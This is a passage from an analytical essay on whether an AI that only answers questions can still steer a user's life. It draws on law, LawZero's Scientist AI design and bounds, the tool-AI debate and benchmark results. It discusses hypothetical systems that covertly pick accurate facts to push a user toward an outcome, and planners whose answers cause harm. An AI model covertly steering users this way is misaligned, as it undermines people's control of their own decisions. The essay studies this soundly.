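For now, Ana's oracle may be outside the regime. Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, reports the FCA's published position that people who use general-purpose AI systems aren't receiving regulated financial advice. He thinks that position deserves serious scrutiny. The FCA is at least aware of the problem, since its 2026 report on the limits of its powers focuses heavily on AI business models and on gaps that expose consumers to harm, according to Lewis Silkin (2026).

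Even if the FCA changed its position and classed the oracle's answers as advice, that wouldn't make them objectionable, because advice is lawful and often what people need. The regime protects investors from unsuitable recommendations by people who are not accountable for them. It doesn't address whether a nurse should be free of influence when she chooses a city.

### Trust without a lie

Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can set aside a transaction even if nobody lied. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the modern English authority, the House of Lords decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for debts owed by their husbands or their husbands' businesses.

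A wife could prove undue influence directly by showing that her husband had pressured her or abused her trust. Alternatively, she could show that she trusted him with her financial affairs and that the transaction called for an explanation, because ordinary motives didn't readily account for it. A court could then presume undue influence unless the other side produced evidence against it. Without the need for an explanation, every birthday present to a trusted relative would be suspect. The judges didn't think that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts normally called for an explanation, because many wives have good reasons to support the business their family lives on.

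Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech, pointed out that someone may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another person's influence. Independent advice can therefore help rebut the presumption, but it isn't always enough. Of the doctrines here, this one best fits the worry that Ana was well informed but still not in charge of her choices.

Undue influence fits Ana's actual case badly, however, because it concerns transactions such as gifts, sales and guarantees, and she gave the oracle's developer nothing beyond whatever she paid to use it. Her landlord did nothing to earn her trust, and a court wouldn't undo her divorce on the grounds that she had read accurate answers about separation law. A court would also have to decide whether trusting a program counts as trusting the company behind it.

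Suppose instead that after eight months Ana pays the developer £30,000, most of her savings, for a retraining package that other colleges sell for £8,000. She has relied on the system for nearly every decision about her future, and the price is hard to explain. A court willing to extend the doctrine of undue influence to programs could presume such influence here, even if every answer about the package had been accurate.

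The presumption could arise in all three versions, because Ana's trust and the transaction are the same in each. The burden of producing evidence would then fall on the developer, which has the records, instead of on Ana, who has only the transcript. With version A, the developer could show that its profits had no effect on the answers. With version C, it would lose the case if it honestly explained how the system works. The doctrine protects people from having their trust exploited, but it would protect Ana only if she had entered into a transaction that a court could set aside.

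### The European ban on manipulative AI

If Ana lived in the European Union, her solicitor could also consider Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans certain AI systems outright, so a complaint has to establish several things together:

| What the article requires | Version A, without a slant | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | No such technique | Arguably, because it secretly picks facts for their effect |
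| The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Neither | Possibly the objective |
| An appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made | No impairment | Hard to show when every answer is accurate |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | None if the new life is good | None if the new life is good |

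An honest oracle like version A does not meet the first requirement, because it answers Ana's question with what the evidence supports, which is not subliminal, manipulative or deceptive. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also leave lawful persuasion outside the ban, describing it as transparent influence that gives people accurate information and helps them evaluate it for themselves.

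That description wouldn't fit version C, because version C conceals its objective. But the third requirement for a violation might not be met. If version A would have given Ana the same 200 answers, she would have made the same decisions without any manipulative technique. Anyone bringing a complaint would need to identify answers that would have differed between the two versions, and show that those answers changed what she did.

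The words "objective or effect" mean that a developer can't defend itself merely by saying that it never wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. This matters for version B because the Commission recognises in its guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training, including from human feedback, without anybody planning it. A slanted version A may distort what Ana does, but a gap in the evidence is hard to describe as a purposeful technique.

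Recital 29, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, says that significant harm may accumulate over time. If each of 200 answers led Ana to choices that cost her £100, she would lose £20,000 in total, which could be significant even though no single loss was. A developer might argue that the phrase doesn't apply to manipulation, because it follows a discussion of systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. That would be strange, since gradual losses hurt people just as much when manipulation causes them.

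Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised a draft of the article for covering only distorted behaviour. They warned that a system might change what people want now, with harmful effects on their behaviour much later, and proposed that the ban cover preferences too. The final text still refers to behaviour. If the answers slowly made Ana value her marriage less, anyone complaining would have to wait until she acted on the change and then show that it had harmed her.

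Franklin and colleagues also proposed defining an informed decision as one made with accurate and sufficient information, full understanding of that information, freedom from manipulation, and awareness of how far the AI system is influencing the choice. Ana probably lacks that awareness in all three versions, since she doesn't know how any of them chooses its answers. Even version A's users may therefore not be making informed decisions under this definition, although the article would ban version A only if it used a prohibited technique.

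### Steering without liability, and liability without steering

A career coach who openly pushes Ana towards a new job at her request is steering her, but isn't necessarily breaking any of these rules. A solicitor who carelessly misstates her share of the house may owe her compensation without having steered her. Judges and legislators made these rules to share out losses, license advisers, prevent the abuse of trust and ban harmful techniques. They also needed rules whose breach people could prove in court, which is partly why the rules depend so much on errors, transactions and harm.

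So if a court rejected Ana's claim, the judgment wouldn't prove that the developer's system had let her direct her own life. The court might have found only that every answer was accurate, or that she had suffered no loss it could compensate. The developer of Version C could win on both grounds even if the system had worked exactly as designed.

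## Does producing only information keep a system from being an agent?

People who call a system like Ana's oracle non-agentic may be making any of three claims. They may mean that it has no goals of its own that it pursues through its answers, that it takes no direct action in the world, or that it has little influence on what happens. All three are true of a pocket calculator, which may be why people slide from one to another. They come apart in Ana's case:

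| | No goals of its own | No direct action | Little influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | True | True | False |
| Version B | Unclear | True | False |
| Version C | False | True | False |

Version A had no goals and did nothing but put text on a screen, yet without it Ana would have stayed where she was.

Which claim matters depends on what someone fears. A system without goals is reassuring to someone who fears that an AI will scheme against its developers. For someone worried that it will empty a company's bank account, it may be enough that the system can't act directly. Neither claim would reassure Ana's husband much. The claim about goals is the most disputed, and "non-agentic" is clearest when it means only that a system has no goals.

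### A planner that only reports its plans

In a dialogue with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky wrote out his idea of a very capable Google Maps as a short program, which Yudkowsky reproduces in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. The program predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome by what the user wants, and reports the best action and its likely effects.

Yudkowsky points out that no program can check every possible action. Google Maps doesn't check every route. Computers can calculate exactly what any sequence of moves does to a Rubik's cube, but they still can't find the shortest solution to every position. A planner therefore has to look for a good answer rather than the best one, and which one it finds depends partly on what its search method can reach easily. If Ana asked such a planner for her options, she would get the ones its search happened to reach,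 and that selection would influence her even though nothing was trying to influence her.

Yudkowsky's objection to the reporting step is more serious. Suppose a chess computer tells a player to move a pawn, and the player asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which nobody could read, so something has to select what to show. He argues that a very capable planner would have to predict how accurate the user's beliefs would be after each possible explanation, then choose one on that basis. The explanation is then an action too, because the system chose it for its effect on the user.

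Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the system tells him that he will soon die of it whatever he does. The patient then ends his life. The answer scores perfectly because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. A summary that Yudkowsky endorsed describes the risk as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the prediction comes true because the patient hears it.

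Other scoring rules have other problems. If the system scored only how good the outcome was, it might say something false that led to a good outcome. If it scored the user's happiness, persuading him to take drugs would earn a high score. Yudkowsky claims only that "just make suggestions" is much harder to turn into a safe program than it sounds, not that any particular failure is certain.

One objection is that this describes only one kind of tool. Yudkowsky has in mind a planner that can do original research and choose explanations by their effects. Showing that such a planner would be dangerous doesn't show that every useful tool is an agent, and Google Maps is evidence that some aren't. Version A doesn't fit Yudkowsky's description either, because it wouldn't choose a prognosis based on how the patient would react. It might still give him the same grim prognosis if the evidence supported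 it, and he might react the same way.

Karnofsky replied with a design in which a fixed procedure displays the plan and answers questions about its effects, without using a scoring rule to choose what to display. People would examine the output, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible, but hard. A system that listed every effect of a plan would never finish, so it has to know which effects people care about. If one plan for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house destroys her music collection, a system that doesn't know music is valuable may leave that out.

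Karnofsky answered that ordinary software developers keep solving this problem. Google Maps doesn't reason as its users do, but it still shows them how it expects a route to work. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to support this conclusion. He cited the winning program in Netflix's contest for recommending films, which blended 107 algorithms. It would be much harder to find out why that program recommended a film.

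Yudkowsky is right that reporting involves selection, but selection doesn't always require a goal. A fixed rule might require every answer about a possible move to include its cost, how long it takes and what share of people regret it. The rule would influence Ana, and somebody had to choose those three facts. But the rule would stay the same even if the system learned which fact was most likely to get her to leave.

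The same year, *Thinking inside the box* concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that a superintelligent system might have flawed goals and great power to pursue them, so they examined ways of controlling it. On their approach, the system may already have goals, and restricting it to answering questions is meant to contain them. LawZero's researchers hope instead to train a system that is very unlikely to develop goals.

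### Training a system without giving it a stake

In their March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, as the 2025 Scientist AI proposal does. A weighing scale has almost no affordances because it can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. LawZero wants its Scientist AI to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

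They define a goal-directed system as one that prefers some outcomes to others when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts things into classes has no such preference if training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it does if its designers give one class double weight. This definition makes it hard for a system to count as having no goals. If a developer trained an oracle to treat missing a case of burnout as twice as bad as a false alarm, the oracle would be slightly goal-directed and would tell too many tired nurses that they were burnt out.

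Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them toward any particular outcome. That seems right, but such a system may still push people in one direction, as version A does when its evidence is slanted.

LawZero's first main idea is to change the training data. People write to persuade, sell and entertain, so a system that learns to imitate their writing may pick up their purposes as well as their knowledge. The researchers therefore want to turn most text into records that somebody said something. For example, "the Sun goes round the Earth" would become "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth", which is true even though the original claim is false. The system would then estimate whether the claim itself is true. If people filled the internet with posts that the Earth was flat, the system would learn about those people but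 wouldn't have to change its view of the Earth.

This could help with the slant in Ana's evidence. The system would treat a glowing post about retraining as evidence that one nurse wrote it, and a good model of the world would have to explain why she did while thousands of contented nurses wrote nothing. But the system could correct for the silent nurses only if it had other evidence about them, such as a survey. The researchers have set out what this transformation of the data must achieve, but haven't published a finished method.

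Bengio and colleagues' second main idea is consequence invariance, which requires that nothing in training reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the system for the real, predicted or desired effects of its answers. This also rules out subtler feedback, such as releasing whichever saved version made the fewest errors after people started using it. If Ana's divorce became known, it could go into a later dataset as one more fact about nurses, but nobody could count it for or against the version that had answered her.

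The system may still predict consequences. It can estimate how many nurses would move if rents fell, or what Ana would do after hearing a certain answer. The rule is that training may correct it for predicting those things badly, but not for bringing them about.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of consequence invariance. Roughly, swapping futures that are equally likely given the past should not change how training treats the system. They illustrate this with a counter that starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time, where the system's forecasts affect the direction. Because left and right are mirror images, a system with this property that pulls the counter towards +10 when it is on the right must pull it equally hard towards −10 when it is on the left. So the system can't pull the counter towards +10 from both sides of zero, as a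 system aiming for +10 would.

They acknowledge two limits. The system could still keep pulling the counter back to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be put into words, which they don't analyse. This matters in Ana's case because moving and staying aren't mirror images. If the evidence makes one of them likelier, we can't swap them under the definition, so this kind of symmetry protects her much less than it protects the counter.

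Bengio and colleagues write in the introduction on LawZero's website that their system "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions, but in the full paper they write that it "is given no stake". The second wording is more careful because it describes only the training, not what the training produces. A system could still end up with a goal by accident, and their safety argument is about how likely that is.

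### The Predictor and the software around it

The Predictor, the central part of the design, takes a question and returns a probability. It is meant to approximate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data and starting assumptions. I'll call those conclusions the honest target. They can be wrong if the data are poor, but they don't depend on a separate policy about what to tell people.

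The scaffold is separate software around the Predictor. It sends the Predictor questions, chooses between self-consistent predictions by audited criteria, and decides what to do with the results. It may take consequences into account only by audited criteria.

The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. The designers name a harmful event, *H*, and the Predictor estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of *H* compared with giving no answer. It measures this in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are

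ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.7. The system would withhold that answer if its threshold were 0.5 but release it if the threshold were 1. The comparison assumes silence is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say cases where silence is also risky need separate analysis.

So the whole system does respond to consequences, even though the Predictor isn't supposed to. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a scaffold might also call on an untrusted AI agent, in which case the whole system could be agentic even if the Predictor wasn't. They claim only that the Predictor is non-agentic, and Ana would be using the whole system.

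Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two restrictions might be enough for a public version. People could ask only for facts, and they couldn't ask how agents would behave. The second restriction is meant to prevent misuse, such as asking what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. Taken literally, it would also stop Ana from asking what nurses like her usually do, or how likely she is to finish her course, though she could still ask about the pay scale. It would therefore remove some of the questions whose answers could influence her most.

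### How likely is training to produce a dangerous Predictor?

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit set for the whole system, compared with never answering anything. They prove that, on certain assumptions,

probability of getting a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

All possible Predictors can be sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the honest target. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band.

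After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most *C* × *R*. The overall probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is an average across the bands, so it is also at most *C* × *R*. For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

The hard part is showing that both numbers are small. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would take many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is that many healthy users gradually become seriously ill. The Predictor might have to pass 100 dangerous replies as safe for each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be

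0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors may not be independent, because one mistaken belief could cause them all. If 1% of Predictors wrongly treated isolation as harmless and therefore passed every dangerous reply, the fraction would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues expect a systematic mistake like this to conflict with other things the Predictor has learned, and training penalises such conflicts. Their expectation is plausible for a belief that a lot of evidence contradicts, but less so where there is little evidence either way.

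They expect *C* to be small because of consequence invariance. If training rewarded Predictors for causing some outcome, it could select the rare ones that were good at causing it, and *C* might be enormous. Without that reward, training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, if they shared some feature that it selects for other reasons.

Nobody can currently calculate either number. Researchers could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. The theorem is useful because it identifies what would have to be true for this kind of training to be safe. It doesn't show that those conditions hold, and the paper doesn't test them on a trained Predictor.

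Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that *C* is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the honest target, so it will eventually be safe if the target is. This doesn't rule out dangerous Predictors before that point.

### An honest Predictor that changes lives

Bengio and colleagues exclude from their argument harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, from people who misuse an honest Predictor, and from agentic systems built on top of one. They also exclude cases where someone has engineered the data or starting assumptions so that honest answers lead to harm, and they leave open what happens when several Predictors interact.

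None of these exclusions applies to version A when it has no slant. It made no mistakes, Ana didn't misuse it, and nobody built an agent on it or tampered with its data. It gave accurate answers and she changed her life. Under LawZero's argument, this outcome is a failure only if the designers had named the change as a harm.

Suppose they had, and *H* was a user ending a marriage she would otherwise have kept. The guardrail would probably withhold the answer about separation law, but most of Ana's questions would look harmless. Say each of the 200 answers raises the log-odds of a divorce by 0.02, and the threshold for withholding an answer is 0.1, so the guardrail releases all of them. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 4, which multiplies the odds by about 55 and turns a 5% chance of divorce into a 74% chance.

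Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable answers could add up to a large effect. They therefore separately assume that the honest target, behind the guardrail, stays within the limit for the whole system. They say someone must check or assume this for each harm and each way of using the system. In this example, the assumption would be false if the limit were below 4.

If the honest target itself exceeds the limit, nearly every Predictor that closely matches it will too. Almost all Predictors in the band nearest the target would then count as dangerous, so *R* would be close to 1 and the bound would rule nothing out. Better training would make things worse by this measure, because it would bring the Predictor closer to a target that counts as dangerous.

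I don't think this is a flaw in the theorem, which is about goals that a system might acquire in training. But it does show that we can have reason to worry about a system's influence even if it has no hidden goals. It's also not obvious that designers should treat a divorce as a harm. Ana's marriage may have been worth leaving, and a guardrail that hid the law from her to keep her in it would reduce the control over her own life that it was meant to protect.

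### Do Ana and her oracle make up one agent?

Even if version A isn't an agent, Ana and version A together arguably are. She has goals and can sign leases, and it has knowledge and can reason quickly. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one part of agency greatly reduces the risk, but a user can supply the part that the designers removed. In LawZero's own design, code around the Predictor can make the whole system agentic. Ana plays a similar role when she chooses the questions and acts on the answers.

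This is a reasonable description of what Ana and the oracle can do together, but it doesn't show that the oracle steered her. Ana was an agent before she typed anything, and we don't usually doubt that a surveyor using a map is in charge. To tell whether the oracle steered her, we need to know whose goals direct the pair.

One way to find out is to change the user. Suppose Ana's colleague Bea wants to stay on the ward until she retires, and starts using the same system. Version A will answer her questions about pensions and night shifts accurately, so the pair will now work towards her staying. Version C's answers will still lean towards the other city, as they did with Ana, because some of the direction comes from the system. The test is harder to apply to a user who is drifting, since she may not yet have a goal for the pair to pursue.

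The joint view is more worrying when the user contributes very little. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) treats directness of impact as one mark of agency. Roughly, a system's impact is more direct when it affects the world without a person in between. An oracle's impact looks indirect because Ana decides what to do with each answer. But if she did whatever the answers suggested without thinking, the oracle's impact would be only slightly less direct than that of a program that could give notice at the hospital for her.

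How much protection she gets from standing between the system and the world depends on how often she checks its answers. Suppose ten important answers are misleading, and checking any one of them would reveal the problem. If she independently checks each answer with a 20% probability, she has about an 89% chance of discovering at least one problem. At 2%, the chance is about 18%. A diagram of the system would look the same in both cases, with a person between the system and the world. Yudkowsky admitted in 2012 that he hadn't made much progress on saying precisely what we gain when a person approves an AI's suggestion.

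People may also take themselves out of the process. Yudkowsky notes that most software acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them, because involving a person would be more trouble than it was worth. Someone could similarly connect version A to a program that applied for every course it described as affordable. Version A would still have no goals, but the person who was supposed to decide which courses to apply for would no longer be doing so.

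### Assistants that learned from approval

The developer of an ordinary AI assistant can't use this argument to claim that its product is non-agentic because it only produces text. Version B, for example, was trained with rewards for how its answers affected the people who rated them, so it wasn't consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues have no argument that *C* is small for a system without that property.

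Fornasiere and colleagues say that a language model trained only to predict human text isn't goal-directed as a predictor, but that people can easily give it goals through feedback training or software that sets it a task. It may also act like an agent by imitating the people whose writing it learned from. Partly for this reason, LawZero wants to start its Predictor from a random network instead of an existing language model. It regards experiments that start from a language model as possible evidence for the approach, not as the final design.

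This doesn't prove that assistants trained on approval have goals of their own. Training that rewards people's reactions to single answers might produce flattery, or a habit of agreeing, without any plan for where a user should live. But the developer can't use LawZero's argument to rule out such a plan. Telling the assistant to give only facts doesn't help much, because its training still influences which facts it tends to choose.

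A developer might try to get the benefit by adding an honest Predictor as a guardrail. LawZero hopes to use its system this way, to check AI agents that people don't fully trust. The guardrail could stop an assistant from telling Ana something likely to cause a harm the designers had specified. But suppose the assistant could answer her question in sixty accurate ways and the guardrail blocked ten. The assistant would still choose among the other fifty, and its way of choosing was learned from what past users liked.

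## Can an answerer limit its long-run effect without starting to steer?

Suppose the developer of version A discovers that people who use it for months change jobs and leave their partners more often than similar people who don't use it. Nothing in the system aims at this, but the developer thinks an oracle shouldn't change so many lives, so it reprograms version A to keep its effect small. After each answer, the new version estimates which way its answers have moved Ana. If they have moved her towards the other city, it picks whichever accurate answer to her next question will move her back.

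In the earlier example, a 60% lean moved Ana 40 units towards the other city on average. The new version would keep her within one unit of zero, because it would cancel each shift with the next. But like version C, it predicts how Ana will react and picks a true sentence to bring about a particular result. They differ only in their target, which is the other city for version C and wherever she would have gone without the system for the new version. On the aim-based view, the developer has turned a system that didn't steer into one that does.

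The new target is also strange. In the earlier example, a perfect answer about whether the move would work out was worth 20 points to Ana, and she would lose all of them if the new version stopped that answer from having any effect. Aiming for equal amounts of encouragement and discouragement is no better, because if seven in ten nurses like her do better after retraining, an evenly balanced account would mislead her.

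However, the developer can correct some leans without predicting anything about Ana. If version A makes staying look bleak because contented nurses write nothing online, the developer can survey those nurses and add the results to its data. That makes the answers more accurate, and it would be the right correction whether Ana then moved to the other city or stayed at home. So when a lean comes from an error the developer can find, the developer can correct it without steering. This doesn't address the errors nobody has found, or the effect of answers that are true.

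### Four ways to limit what remains

There are at least four ways to deal with this remaining effect, and they differ a lot in how much the system has to know about Ana:

| Response | What the system needs to know | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among accurate answers without regard to consequences | Her question | A lean that serves an aim | Slants in the evidence remain |
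| Withhold answers likely to cause a specified harm | Her circumstances and probable reactions | Some of the harms on the list | True answers that she may need |
| Tell her where her questions are heading | Her past questions, and perhaps what similar users did | Drifting without noticing | The oracle raises a topic, and may plant an idea |
| Leave review to her or a third party at set times | Nothing new, if she keeps the transcript | Big steps that nobody has thought through | Time and privacy |

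The first response fully satisfies the aim-based view. The system could follow a fixed rule about what each answer includes, or draw at random from the accurate answers. But a random draw passes on any slant in the material. Suppose version A has found ten relevant facts about retraining, seven encouraging and three discouraging, and has room for three. All three will be encouraging about 29% of the time, and all three discouraging less than 1% of the time. A random draw might also leave out the application deadline, which Ana may need more than any other fact. A rule that always includes deadlines would prevent that omission, and the developer can write one without predicting what anyone will do.

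Withholding answers requires far more prediction. LawZero's guardrail, which blocks an answer if it would raise the chance of a specified harm too much, can miss small effects that add up. A guardrail that kept a running total for each user would catch them. If each answer raised the log-odds of divorce by 0.02 and the limit for the whole eight months were 1, the system would stop after 50 answers, when a 5% chance of divorce would have risen to about 12.5%. But it would then refuse to tell Ana what a flat costs, although the fifty-first answer is no more dangerous than the first. If she knew the rule, she would also learn from the refusal that a program had classed her marriage as in danger, which might affect her more than any rent figure.

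Predictions about individuals are also often wrong. Suppose that among 1,000 people who ask about separation law, the answer would lead 50 to end a marriage they would otherwise have kept. A guardrail that catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 would refuse 45 people who were at risk and 95 who weren't. So about two-thirds of the people refused would lose a true answer without being protected from anything, and some of them may be trying to leave a violent partner.

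On the aim-based view, this is still steering, because the system chooses its answers based on where they would lead. But the aim is narrow, and the developer can publish it. Most people would probably accept such steering to prevent a harm like suicide, but it is hard to see what gives the developer the right to decide when the outcome is divorce.

The third response, telling Ana where her questions are heading, breaks the rule that an honest oracle never raises a topic. How much this matters depends on what the system tells her. It could tell her that 22 of her last 50 questions were about jobs, 15 about flats and 13 about the law, which only describes what she has done. Or it could forecast that 30% of people who ask these questions separate within a year. That might get her to consider separating when she hadn't before, and if the forecast is correct, seven in ten of the people who hear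 it weren't going to separate within the year. Her reaction could also change her own chances, so the forecast answers a self-affecting question that she never asked.

A system that chooses when to speak could also influence Ana through its timing, for example by waiting until the evening after an argument. If every user got a count after every 50 questions, the system would have no such choice. The counts would still be a small breach of the rule, but they would give the system very little opportunity to set Ana's agenda, which is presumably what the rule is meant to prevent. She could also agree to the counts before asking her first question, which would make them something she requested.

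Review by Ana or a friend requires the least of the system. She asks about 25 questions a month, so a friend could read a month's transcript in an evening. The friend may well try to steer her, but Ana knows the friend's opinions and can argue with them. However, the friend also learns things about her marriage, possibly before her husband does. Reviews also work best for people who have somebody to ask. Akbulut and colleagues found hints in their experiment that regular AI advice makes people less comfortable asking others. If so, the people who relied most on an oracle might be the least likely to arrange a review.

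Someone with access to the system would still have to check how it chooses its answers, because the transcript doesn't show this. With that check, the first and fourth responses complement each other. The system ignores consequences when it answers, and people who care about Ana review the overall direction. This limits the system's long-run effect without requiring it to predict where her life is going, but it won't help someone who skips the reviews.

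### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Developers of ordinary assistants have written their own rules on these questions. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules, forbids an assistant to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own", directly or indirectly (OpenAI, 2025). It says steering could include concealing relevant facts, emphasising some viewpoints over others, or refusing to discuss controversial topics. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention small edits in two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, but no change to this rule.

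The rule expresses the aim-based view. Version C breaks the rule if the aim is its own, but version A doesn't, even with slanted evidence, because it isn't trying to achieve anything. The example of refusing to discuss a topic also counts against the second response, since a system can push people in a direction by staying silent.

But an assistant with no agenda "of its own" can still serve someone else's. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can tell the assistant to argue for one side. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business has it answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A retraining college could presumably have it argue for retraining. OpenAI prohibits some intentional deception in its usage policies, and it doesn't want third parties to introduce biases into ChatGPT itself that could undermine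 people's ability to form informed opinions. Even so, the answers Ana gets could serve the college's agenda.

Another of OpenAI's rules expresses the consent-based view. An assistant must not covertly pursue goals that materially influence what it tells people, unless it has explicit instructions to do so or there is disclosure and consent "at the relevant authority level". That level may be OpenAI's, the business's or the user's, so the person whose life changes isn't always the one who must consent.

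OpenAI also wants assistants to tell people about possible side effects of their advice, especially those the request didn't clearly imply. An assistant that advised Ana to rent a flat might mention how this could affect her claim to the house. An honest oracle would have to wait for her to ask. OpenAI's rule resembles the third response, but it concerns the effects of particular advice or actions, and it is unclear whether it covers a direction that emerges only over 200 answers.

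In a section added in October 2025, OpenAI takes the autonomy-based view that the assistant should help people find their own way instead of deciding for them. In one example, a user who isn't sure they still like their boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI approves a reply that says only the user can decide and suggests thinking back to when things started to change. It rejects a reply that says asking the question shows the relationship is over. The approved reply is clearly better, but it still directs the user's attention to when things began to go wrong. It could equally have suggested thinking about what was still good.

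Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training to describe the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the constitution replaced an approach based on a simple list. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because rules often don't account for particular situations.

Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, which fits the autonomy-based view. Anthropic considers people's reliance on Claude acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection, which is close to Christman's test of whether a desire is a person's own. By this standard, it would be fine for Ana to rely on Claude for rent figures. If she also relied on Claude for all her emotional support, Anthropic would want Claude to show that it cares about her having other support.

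Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing and hopes they will leave conversations feeling better off, which is closer to the outcome-based view. An assistant that did this would sometimes choose what to tell Ana for its effect on her life, so on the aim-based view, it would be steering her. Anthropic limits this by telling Claude not to be paternalistic or impose its own idea of what is good for people, and it admits that wellbeing is hard to balance against autonomy. Unlike an oracle, Claude is also supposed to volunteer information, such as other bugs it notices when someone asks it to fix one.

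Anthropic and OpenAI would probably disagree about how to respond to a tired nurse who keeps asking at midnight about flats. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude might ask how she is. OpenAI's rule on agendas suggests helping her explore her options without trying to influence what she decides, although OpenAI also wants its assistants to have people's best interests at heart. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.

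### How often models leave decisions to people

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency, which they define as people's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour and rated their quality, and the researchers kept a varied set of 500. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for each fault on a list. Another OpenAI model, o3, did the marking. The averages were low:

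| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Respecting an unusual value that the user has stated | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false statement, without a request to do so | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
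| Encourage Learning | Guiding a learner without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to become someone's partner or financial adviser, for example | 33.0% |

Avoid Value Manipulation comes closest to measuring steering. The user states a strange value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between it and something conventional, such as money. Ana might want the job that starts on a palindromic date, although another job pays more. A model scores well if it helps her act on that preference, and badly if it pushes her towards the money. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values to avoid triggering the models' safety filters. This helps keep the filters from distorting the results, but it also makes the results weaker evidence of how models treat ordinary values, such as wanting to keep a marriage going.

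In the tests of whether models defer decisions to the user, the user asks the model to make an important decision, promises to act on the reply, and argues that the model should decide, perhaps because the user is too stressed. The researchers added these arguments because the models consistently deferred without them. With the arguments, the typical reply expressed hesitation but ended by recommending what to do.

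Anthropic's models scored highest on deferring decisions, averaging 59.5%, followed by Google's (42.5%), Meta's (30.3%), OpenAI's (26.1%) and xAI's (17.8%). But Anthropic's models did worst on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, while Meta's scored 56.2% and xAI's 52.0%. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that xAI's models do well when supporting agency means following instructions and badly when it means resisting them. So the same developer can look best or worst at respecting people's control over their lives, depending on the test. These results predate Anthropic's 2026 constitution, so they aren't evidence about its effects.

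Models from the same company also differed greatly. On deferring decisions, o3 scored 48.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. o3 marked its own replies and may have favoured them, but three other models marked 20 of the 25 and ranked them in much the same order. o3's marks also agreed moderately well with the average judgments of 468 people, who assessed 900 replies.

An honest oracle would do badly on some of these tests. In the misinformation tests, the user makes a false statement without asking anything, so the oracle would have nothing to answer. Sturgeon and colleagues count speaking up as support for the user's agency, but the oracle is meant to respect that agency by staying silent. Ana might well have preferred a system that corrected her if she mentioned in passing that a divorced woman always keeps the house.

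### What a test of single answers can miss

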